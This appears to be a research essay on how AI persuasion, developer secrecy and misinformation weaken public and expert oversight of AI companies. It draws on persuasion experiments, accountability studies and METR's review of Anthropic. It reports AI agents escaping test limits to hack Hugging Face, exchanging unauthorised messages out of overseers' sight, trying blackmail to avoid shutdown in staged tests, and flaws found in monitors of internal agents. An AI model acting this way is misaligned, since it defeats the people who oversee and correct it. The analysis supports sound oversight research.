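Spending on AI campaign ads doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that such ads may backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI. The ads are also mostly videos that people watch passively, whereas the strongest laboratory results come from conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, but those reports don't measure the effect on people's beliefs.

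Legal bans can also take effect too late. PolitiFact reported in June that Facebook had shown AI-made ads imitating a Senate candidate in Texas about 1.4 million times. Texas bans political deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings), but only in the 30 days before an election.

### The case that the alarm is overstated

Many researchers think people see less misinformation than is usually assumed, with or without AI. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of what people see online and found that false and extreme content makes up a small part of most people's information. By one estimate, fake news websites account for 0.1% of Americans' media diet, including television. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

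Budak and colleagues blame part of this gap on large numbers cited without a total for comparison. Before the 2016 US election, content from a Russian propaganda operation reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but it made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. The Texas advertisements' 1.4 million views also look small by this standard. Facebook's 20 most popular US posts in early 2023 had 776 million views, 0.04% of the total, so Americans viewed about two trillion items on the site in three months. But the advertisements' views matter more if most of them came from people who could vote in Texas.

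Averages also hide how unevenly people encounter false content. During the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites. Budak and colleagues think platforms' algorithms contribute less to this than people assume, because the heaviest consumers of such material seek it out.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that producing more misinformation will not make people consume more of it unless they wanted more than they could find. False stories are already free, plentiful and mostly unread. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in corrupt ones. Better fakes would add little, since a real photograph with a false caption is often enough to mislead people. AI can also make reliable news more appealing, and people see far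 more reliable news than misinformation. For AI to tip the balance toward misinformation, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news.

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument about demand in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*. People often want to hold a belief because it suits their interests or their group, but they need a respectable justification, and pundits and media outlets compete to supply one. On this account, removing a false story does little, because its audience will find another that serves the same purpose. AI could still do harm, though, if people hold back from convenient beliefs because they can't defend them, since a chatbot could give them a good argument for anything.

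Simon and Altay add that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. They cite 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay are also unconvinced that AI companions will have unusual political influence, because even romantic partners rarely argue each other into new political views.

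They also cite an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 people, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too sceptical of true news. This supports the view that people aren't gullible, but it is only partly reassuring about AI control, because a public that recognises every fake can still dismiss a true report about a dangerous system.

Researchers still disagree about how harmful misinformation is. Another commentary in *Nature*, described in *Scientific American*, argues that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. The disagreement is harder to settle because platforms have restricted researchers' access to data, as *Misinformed about misinformation* reports. Most of the evidence comes from rich democracies. Budak and colleagues accept that the harm may be worse elsewhere, as do Simon, Altay and Mercier.

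### Which of these objections still hold

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 weaken the objection that AI adds little to existing methods of persuasion. Simon and Altay's 2025 claim that AI was not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages was reasonable at the time. Since then, AI has been more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, at least in text and with strangers.

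The results also cast doubt on how well people's natural vigilance protects them in conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. These results are consistent with the finding that people are good at spotting false news, because a headline about an outrageous event is easier to judge than a statistic late in a long argument about pensions. But they do mean that a persuasive chatbot's accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and instruct it.

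The demand argument is weaker for chatbots than for websites. Someone who visits a conspiracy site has usually gone looking for it, while someone who asks a chatbot about a new law may have no view and accept the answer. In 2025, only about 7% of people in an international survey used AI to get news, although use was growing. Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside the possibility that chatbots would befriend people before misinforming them, because they considered it speculative. Automated two-way conversations with voters bring that possibility closer, but it is still unclear whether they work.

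The point about attention still holds, and Hackenburg and colleagues make it in both papers. Their results also support the sceptics on personalisation, which barely helped, and on how quickly most persuasion fades. The small shifts between Trump and Harris fit the older finding that committed voters are hard to persuade. Laboratory results from better chatbots don't overturn the studies of exposure, because those studies count what people actually saw, although many of them describe the internet before 2021.

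### AI as a corrector of false beliefs

AI can also persuade people of things that are true. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, and had a chatbot respond with evidence to the reasons they gave. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Simon and Altay, the chatbot did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This matters because a method that made people doubt everything would not be a useful correction.

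Later work supports and extends the finding. Waldron describes a study in which AI's arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on deference to a machine. Simon and Altay list other experiments in which conversations with AI reduced worries about HPV vaccination and increased support for action on climate change. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

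Chatbots' ability to correct false beliefs is also limited. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment that used ChatGPT to try to bring people's views on economic questions into line with the consensus among economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. If chatbots come to seem partisan, they could lose influence with the people who most need correcting. Conspiracy theorists already distrust Wikipedia, and they can avoid a chatbot that argues with them.

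In a 2026 paper that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Costello and colleagues found that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether AI improves or damages beliefs therefore depends largely on who instructs it and who chooses to talk to it. People may well learn something when they ask an accurate chatbot a sincere question, but they may not when they receive messages from a covert campaign. Counting the studies on each side won't show which of these happens more often.

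### What premise 1 can claim

The evidence does not establish that AI has made the public's beliefs less accurate overall. Establishing that would require comparing what people believe now with what they would have believed without AI, and persuasion experiments don't make that comparison. If a person's beliefs become less accurate during a conversation with one model, that doesn't show they would have been more accurate without AI, because the person might otherwise have spent that time looking at a misleading advertisement.

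There is good evidence that anyone with access to a capable model can now use it to argue in text for almost any position more persuasively than skilled people can, and that readers are poor at noticing when the model's claims are false. This makes public opinion more vulnerable than before, even if the difficulty of getting people's attention has so far prevented most of the damage. The danger would grow if people began regularly discussing politics with chatbots whose owners had an interest in the outcome.

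Limited attention may protect small groups of decision-makers less than it protects voters. A legislator's adviser who has to understand an AI bill by the next morning will read a long, fact-filled answer from an AI, and may ask for another. No experiment here tested such advisers, so applying the results to them is a guess. But they matter more to the control of AI than the average survey participant.

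The sceptics' evidence about exposure to fake news doesn't bear on secrecy, which Premise 1 also covers. Someone convinced by the sceptics can still accept the premise because of what AI companies withhold, but should then expect better access to those companies to help more than a campaign against deepfakes.

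## Public oversight of AI developers when information is poor

Premise 2 is that a degraded information ecosystem weakens outside correction of AI developers. Outsiders have to judge a company that knows far more about its models than they do. Economists and political scientists call this a principal–agent problem and have studied it for decades in governments and ordinary companies.

### Overseeing someone who knows more

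A principal relies on another party, the agent, to act in the principal's interest. The agent in this theory is a person or organisation, not an AI agent. When a driver takes a car to a garage, the driver is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The driver can't tell whether the brakes needed replacing, or how carefully the mechanic replaced them. Oversight is whatever the principal does to find out such things and respond to them.

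People outside an AI company can't see what its tests showed or how much effort went into its safeguards. Voters also rely on legislators to oversee the company, and legislators rely on regulators. Voters may not know whether their legislators did anything about AI, and legislators may not know whether the regulators' inspections were any good.

The theory fits AI developers imperfectly, because a mechanic has agreed to work for the driver, while a developer works for its owners and owes the public only what the law or its own promises require. Where the law requires little, outsiders could discover a problem and still have no right to do anything about it.

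Poor information can also make a company less careful, because it is less likely to be caught. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by skipping a safety test but lose $50 million if overseers found out. If it cares only about money, it runs the test as long as the chance of discovery is above 20%. If secrecy lowers that chance from 30% to 15%, the company stops testing, even though the law hasn't changed. A fall from 60% to 30% would have made no difference. Doubling the penalty would restore the incentive, but a penalty is useless after an irreversible loss of control. Developers' staff also have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so the real incentive to test is stronger than in this example.

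### Inspections and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time checking on federal agencies. They distinguished between "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, and "fire alarms", in which legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups spot problems, complain and seek a remedy. They argued that Congress preferred fire alarms, and that this preference had been mistaken for neglect. Patrols spend time on work that turns out to be fine, and they miss problems outside the sample. Answering a complaint also earns a legislator the gratitude of whoever made it.

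An inspector needs access to the company's records and enough expertise to understand them. The company must not be able to steer the inspector towards the parts that look good. Oversight that relies on complaints can work with less expertise among legislators, but somebody has to notice the problem, know who caused it, be free to speak and get a busy legislator's attention.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works best when people know they have been harmed. A family whose benefit payment doesn't arrive will complain without prompting. A weakness in the system that monitors an AI company's internal agents harms nobody until an AI system exploits it, so until then there is no victim to complain. Only the company's employees and the few outsiders given access could raise the alarm. In the adversarial form of loss of control, the first complaint from the general public might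 come too late to help.

Legislators do respond to the incidents they hear about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked four developers to give evidence. Its possible questions included whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). These responses were sensible, but they followed an incident that had already made the news. Legislators who have to ask whether a reporting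 requirement exists can't assume that they would learn of similar incidents.

Complaints can also become too numerous to be useful. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which institutions take in information from the public, process it and report back. AI makes it easy to write a fluent, well-argued submission, but officials still need time to read each one. An agency could therefore miss an important complaint even if every submission it received were honest. Officials have also tended to treat a carefully written letter as a sign that its author knows or cares a lot about the subject, which is no longer a safe assumption.

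### What news coverage does to accountability in other fields

Whether information improves oversight is hard to test because journalists go where the problems are. A badly run town may get more investigative reporting than a well-run one, which would make reporting look harmful. The most convincing studies therefore use differences in news coverage that have little to do with how well the people being covered behave.

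In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), Snyder and Strömberg used the fact that US newspaper markets and congressional districts have different boundaries. A newspaper's editors have good reason to cover a representative if nearly all their readers live in that district, but less reason if the readers are spread evenly over five districts, because each representative then interests only a fifth of them. They found that where the boundaries matched poorly, newspapers covered the local representative less and voters were less likely to recall the representative's name. Those representatives also appeared less often as witnesses at congressional hearings and voted against their party less often, and their areas received less federal money. This evidence covers several steps, from coverage to voters' knowledge to politicians' effort to policy.

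In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) studied how Indian state governments responded to floods and poor harvests between 1958 and 1992. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in the food that the government distributed. In a state at the 75th percentile for circulation, the same fall was associated with a 2.28% rise. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the difference. Besley and Burgess adjusted for income and other differences between states, but circulation wasn't randomly assigned, so the causal evidence is weaker than it would be if circulation had varied through an accident of boundaries.

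*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) used accidents of timing to test whether news coverage affects government relief. The study examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, and measured how crowded the news was by the time US television broadcasts gave to their top three stories. Disasters that coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, got less coverage and were less likely to receive American relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Coverage depended even more on the type of disaster. A food shortage had to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news.

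The study most relevant to AI developers, *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022), compared violations of federal rules at listed companies' local facilities before and after a nearby newspaper closed. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, and local economic conditions did not explain the increase. The rise in violations is small, but it includes only those that regulators found, and the true increase would be larger if newspapers had also been tipping off regulators. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious.

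### How much of this applies to AI

Together, these studies are strong evidence that information affects accountability, because they cover politicians and companies in two very different countries and all point in the same direction. They also show that the effect does not require anyone to lie, since voters with poor coverage of their representative knew less but had no false beliefs to correct.

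The sizes of these effects don't carry over to frontier AI developers. Unlike a chemical plant in a town whose only newspaper has closed, these companies are covered every day by journalists all over the world. Overseers might learn nothing new from another hundred articles if every journalist has the same press release. Access to what happens inside the companies is scarce, and none of the four studies measured the effect of increasing it.

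The subjects of these studies were also easier to understand than AI. A reporter can see a flood, and a government knows how to distribute food. Experts disagree about which measurements of AI systems indicate danger, so a well-informed legislator may still not know what to demand. None of the studies measured rare catastrophes. A company that breaks fewer rules is probably safer, but most rules have little to do with its worst possible accident.

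The finding about volcanoes and food shortages probably applies to AI too. An AI system hacking another company is sudden, has an obvious culprit and makes a good story, like a volcano. A gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, is more like a food shortage. News coverage may therefore help much more with adversarial loss of control than with the gradual kind.

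### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Frontier developers have begun to allow outside inspections, and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is among the most detailed. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. This matters for oversight because when models help build their successors, outsiders have less time to examine each generation.

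According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it. METR compared the company's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

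| What METR estimated | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall speed of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate | 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising |
| Growth in benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Growth in benchmark scores, other ways of analysing the data | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth in benchmark scores when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |
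| Share of the speed-up that is due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

The benchmark results alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration (1.1) to nearly a tripling (2.9). METR estimated about 2, partly because of other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't judge how much the unpublished evidence should narrow the range. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

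Anthropic says it redacts the details because they are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. If this is true, publishing them could make AI harder to control. The reason is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same details are valuable to it. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial value weighed more in each redaction.

A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full assessment, and Anthropic refused. In the company's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted that some material might be unfit for publication, but said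 that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure, because rivals can't learn from a document they never see. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader increases the chance of a leak, and that members of a parliamentary committee are not trained to guard trade secrets. Those risks would be a better reason to use secure reading rooms, or to show the evidence to a few technical advisers, than to show legislators nothing.

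### An accurate statement that left out the doubt

The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written in private. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above two.

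In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "about double" would have been more informative to the public than "not yet double".

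On these figures, the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so a fact-checker who saw only that statement would have found nothing to correct. But it left out how uncertain that estimate was, which was what an overseer most needed to know.

In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. One weakness was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and imprecise to show much about the overall level of risk. In this case, METR could criticize the argument because it had access to it.

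### Whether secrecy matters more than falsehood

Secrecy is probably a bigger problem than false claims for the oversight of AI developers, although most public discussion of the information ecosystem is about false claims. Overseers who can see the evidence have a good chance of exposing a false claim about it, but without the evidence they may be unable to tell a false claim from a true one. Chin and colleagues' account of control lists ways that sensing can fail, including distortion, insufficient detail and indicators that lag behind events. This case involves several of these failures. The redactions removed detail, and the August wording was a mild distortion.

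Someone who follows only public launches could be a generation behind the models that developers use internally. Brinsa points out that METR saw the dates on which new models became available to most Anthropic staff, including models the company never released. In Reed and Elmore's parliamentary exchange *USA* (2026), the UK government says that its AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. But a developer's staff may already have been using such a model for research by then. For this reason, a January 2025 article included in METR's *Updates* (2026) argues that testing before deployment is not enough.

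Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if a seller can prove the quality of a product, buyers will treat silence as bad news. When the restaurants with the best hygiene scores display them, customers assume that the others have something to hide, so the next-best restaurants display theirs, and so on down to the worst. Verrecchia (1983) showed that this does not hold when disclosure itself harms the seller, for example by helping competitors, because silence then has an innocent explanation. Anthropic's redactions are an example. Outsiders can't conclude that the hidden evidence is alarming, because the company might have redacted reassuring evidence for the same commercial reason. They do know that evidence was redacted, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

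However, Premise 1 is that the information ecosystem is getting worse, and it is not clear that secrecy is increasing. METR lists eight reviews or tests of particular companies' models and systems between March and early November 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing a lot in August, some of it alarming.

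Outsiders know more about frontier developers than they did in 2024, but they may still have fallen further behind because there is much more to know. A company whose AI speeds up its research will have more unpublished results, even if it publishes the same proportion of them. This gap still counts as degradation, because outsiders would know less than they could, but it is a different trend from the spread of falsehoods.

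False reports do more harm when oversight of AI developers depends on complaints. An official who investigates invented scandals has less time for real ones, and an employee's true report is easier to dismiss when fakes are common. Developers' secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't check which reports are true.

### A public that is already worried

Americans do not seem to need much more information to be concerned about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026 by the AP-NORC research centre, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), by Our World in Data, reaches its title's conclusion by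 comparing five surveys. These figures would be surprising if information were so poor that the public could not see a danger.

This is a serious objection to the idea that misinformation has lulled people into ignoring AI, but a weaker one to the argument about oversight. Someone can be very worried about AI without knowing which company has weak safeguards, whether a proposed law would strengthen them, or how their own representative voted. Snyder and Strömberg found that this kind of specific knowledge varied with press coverage, as did how hard representatives worked.

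Surveys of what people know about AI are rarer than surveys of how they feel about it. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults to identify the use of AI in six everyday examples, such as email spam filters and product recommendations, and 30% got all six right (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). In a 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, almost half of respondents thought that a chatbot like ChatGPT looks up exact answers in a database. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither covered safeguards or company practices, so they are only indirect evidence. It would be more useful to ask people what developers must report, and to whom.

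Voters can sometimes choose well without detailed knowledge of an issue. For *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) interviewed Los Angeles voters about five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like those who had studied the details. A worried voter could decide about an AI bill by finding out where the AI companies stand. This weakens the case for educating everybody about AI, but the shortcut works only if voters can tell who is behind each side of a campaign.

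The three-step model of correction used earlier also shows why worry isn't enough. With the original chances of detection, belief and action at 90%, 80% and 50%, the chance of correction was 36%. Suppose public alarm raises the chance of action to 80%, but secrecy reduces the chance of detection to 40%. The chance of correction then falls to about 26% (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8). If detection had stayed at 90%, the same alarm would have raised the chance of correction to about 58%.

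### Oversight by experts

A more difficult objection is that the public's knowledge hardly matters, because experts do the overseeing and voters won't find flaws in a monitoring system. Bot Mutiny mentions an exercise in which the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the systems it was using, although METR has not verified this. This looks like outside correction that required no public pressure over those particular flaws. Experts can do such work even in a society full of conspiracy theories, provided that the company gives them access and takes them seriously.

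The objection defeats any version of the argument that relies on voters to notice technical problems. But expert oversight has information problems too. Companies decide which inspectors to admit and what the inspectors may examine. Of the eight company reviews on METR's list, six concern Anthropic and two concern OpenAI. Developers that never invite inspectors don't appear on such a list, and they may need inspection most.

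Access can also shrink once the work has begun. During the assessment of Anthropic, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These facts don't show that METR softened its findings, and a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have publicised the redactions. But METR needs a company's permission to return, which puts it in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right to enter.

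Some internal bodies have stronger rights but may not use them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not demanded one.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss of control is too immature for experts to simply certify that a model is safe. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on tests of its behaviour may only have learned to do well on those tests. AI evaluators have to rely on judgement because they lack agreed standards like those accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra thinks proper standards can't develop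 unless other researchers can see the evidence behind these judgements. Redacting this evidence may therefore slow improvements in expert oversight.

Experts outside a company also seldom have the power to stop it. They have to convince executives or public officials, and a costly step such as delaying a release will usually need more support than a software patch. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing. The disaster study gives some reason to think that even professionals depend on the wider flow of news. The officials who allocate American disaster relief have better sources than the evening news, but the Olympics still affected which countries got help.

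## How warning signs are missed, disbelieved or explained away

A warning sign is an observable event or finding that should make a reasonable person think losing control of AI is more likely. People who work on AI safety often call a dramatic one a "warning shot". Part of premise 2 is that bad information makes people miss or dismiss warning signs, and there were enough warning signs in the summer of 2026 to test that claim.

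### From an event to a lesson

For a warning sign to do much good, it must occur, somebody must detect it and disclose it to people who could act, and those people must believe it and attribute it to the right cause. Even if only a small share of warning signs is lost at each of these five stages, the total loss can be large, as in the three-step model of correction.

Even the successful response to ozone depletion had trouble with detection. In the early 1980s a NASA satellite recorded very low ozone levels over Antarctica, but the data-processing software flagged them as probable errors. British scientists using ground instruments were the first to announce the ozone hole, in 1985.

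People can also accept that a warning sign is real but blame the wrong cause. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing publicly drew attention to the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, and other 737 MAXs kept flying. The US aviation regulator had estimated internally that, without a fix, the plane's flight-control software might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Less than five months after the first crash, a second one in Ethiopia killed 157 people. Aviation investigates its accidents more thoroughly than almost any other industry, so AI companies and their regulators are unlikely to do better at first.

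### What counts as a warning sign

An observation is evidence of danger if it is more likely to occur when the danger is real than when it isn't, regardless of how frightening the observation is or how much damage was done.

In staged laboratory tests for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 AI models control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such case in real use.

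Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current models would act against their overseers in real use. If such models would produce the blackmail result 90% of the time, and harmless ones would produce it 60% of the time because the scenario pushes them towards it, the estimate should rise only to about 14%, so the experiment is a weak warning sign. Evidence that was ten times as likely to come from dangerous models as from harmless ones would raise the estimate to about 53%.

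Many people heard a stronger version. When Anthropic first described a test of this kind in May 2025, TechCrunch's headline was that the company's new model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline. The article explained that the company in the test was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline would not have known. A false alarm is a reported warning sign that is fabricated, mistaken or heavily exaggerated, and the headline comes close to being one even though the experiment was real. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related complaint, comparing studies of scheming AI to 1970s studies that credited apes with language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on controls.

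A near miss is a warning sign even if it does no damage, but people often treat it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly, even though luck doesn't make the next mission any safer.

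A disaster that everyone blames on hackers is harder to classify. Suppose an AI system causes a blackout while pursuing its own goal, and investigators blame a foreign government's hackers. A reasonable person who trusted the investigators would not become more worried about losing control of AI, but anyone who knew the facts should. The blackout is therefore best classified as a warning sign that failed at the fifth stage. If hackers really had directed the AI system, the blackout would mainly be a warning about misuse, which calls for different safeguards.

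### How false alarms hide real ones

Suppose officials receive 20 reports of dangerous AI behaviour in a year, of which 10 are real. Each report then has a 50% chance of being real. If the number of false reports rises from 10 to 90, that chance falls to 10%. Officials who investigate only reports with at least a 25% chance of being real would then investigate none and miss all 10 real incidents.

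| False reports (with 10 real ones) | Chance that a given report is real | Real incidents investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 29 | 26% | 10 |
| 31 | 24% | 0 |
| 90 | 10% | 0 |

Because the officials treat all the reports alike, they go from catching everything to catching nothing as soon as the number of false reports passes 30. This happens without anyone having to persuade them that a particular true report is false.

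A 25% threshold would be much too high for a possible catastrophe. If an investigation costs $1 million and catching a real incident is worth $4 million, the break-even probability is 25%. If catching one is worth $1 billion, officials should investigate any report with more than a 0.1% chance of being real. But they also have a limited number of investigators. If they can staff only 20 investigations and pick 20 of the 100 reports at random, they would find two real incidents on average.

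A quick check can help a lot. Suppose it lets through 90% of real reports and 20% of false ones. That leaves 9 real reports and 18 false ones, so each remaining report has a 33% chance of being real, and the officials will investigate them all. For AI incidents, the best quick check is often to look at the developer's logs. Officials without access to the logs have to judge a report by how plausible it sounds.

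Plausible warning signs about AI could be misleading in early 2026. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January. Screenshots soon spread of agents proposing private channels that humans could not read. Harlan Stewart, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into three of the most popular ones. Two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart had no wish to play down the danger of AI, since his employer argues that advanced AI could kill everyone. The security company Wiz also found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that humans could easily post as agents.

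Less than four months later, agents at OpenAI did start using improvised message boards without their developer's permission. Someone who had concluded from Moltbook that such stories were nonsense would have been badly prepared for this true one. The correction was accurate, but it applied only to particular screenshots and was not evidence of what agents would do elsewhere.

### When true evidence can pass for fake

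The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once fakes are known to be common. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. In some versions the politician called the story fake and stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while in others he or she used the accusation of fakery to rally supporters against opponents. The experiments compared these responses with alternatives such as an apology or silence.

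Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. But the denials worked only when participants had read about the scandal, and had little or no effect when participants had seen it on video. They also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, so the experiments don't support the broader fear that each false claim of "fake news" makes people doubt everything.

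The evidence in AI incidents is mostly text, such as logs, transcripts and posts, so the liar's dividend seems a bigger problem for AI warnings than for a politician caught on camera. The reassuring result for video may not last, since the experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video was widely available. On the other hand, few voters want to believe an AI company the way supporters want to believe a politician.

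In the 2026 incidents, the more important arguments were about what kind of incident each one was and whether anyone had to report it. The developers did not need to claim that real evidence was fake.

### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the events in order. At several points, the people who had noticed something were not the people who could have acted on it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
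|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI's agents exchange unauthorised messages and reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 2 June | A moderator removes strange posts from a German wiki | The moderator |
| 22 June | The agents' activity on the wiki stops | Probably some OpenAI staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI responds to a failure in its own systems | Security staff, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
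| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | The public |
| 28 July | The UK's AI Security Institute finds agents misbehaving in its tests | The institute |
| 4 August | The institute publishes its findings | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on Hugging Face | The public |
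| 4–5 September | Reuters and outside researchers reveal the wiki activity, and OpenAI confirms it | The public |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | The public |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | The public |

### Hugging Face

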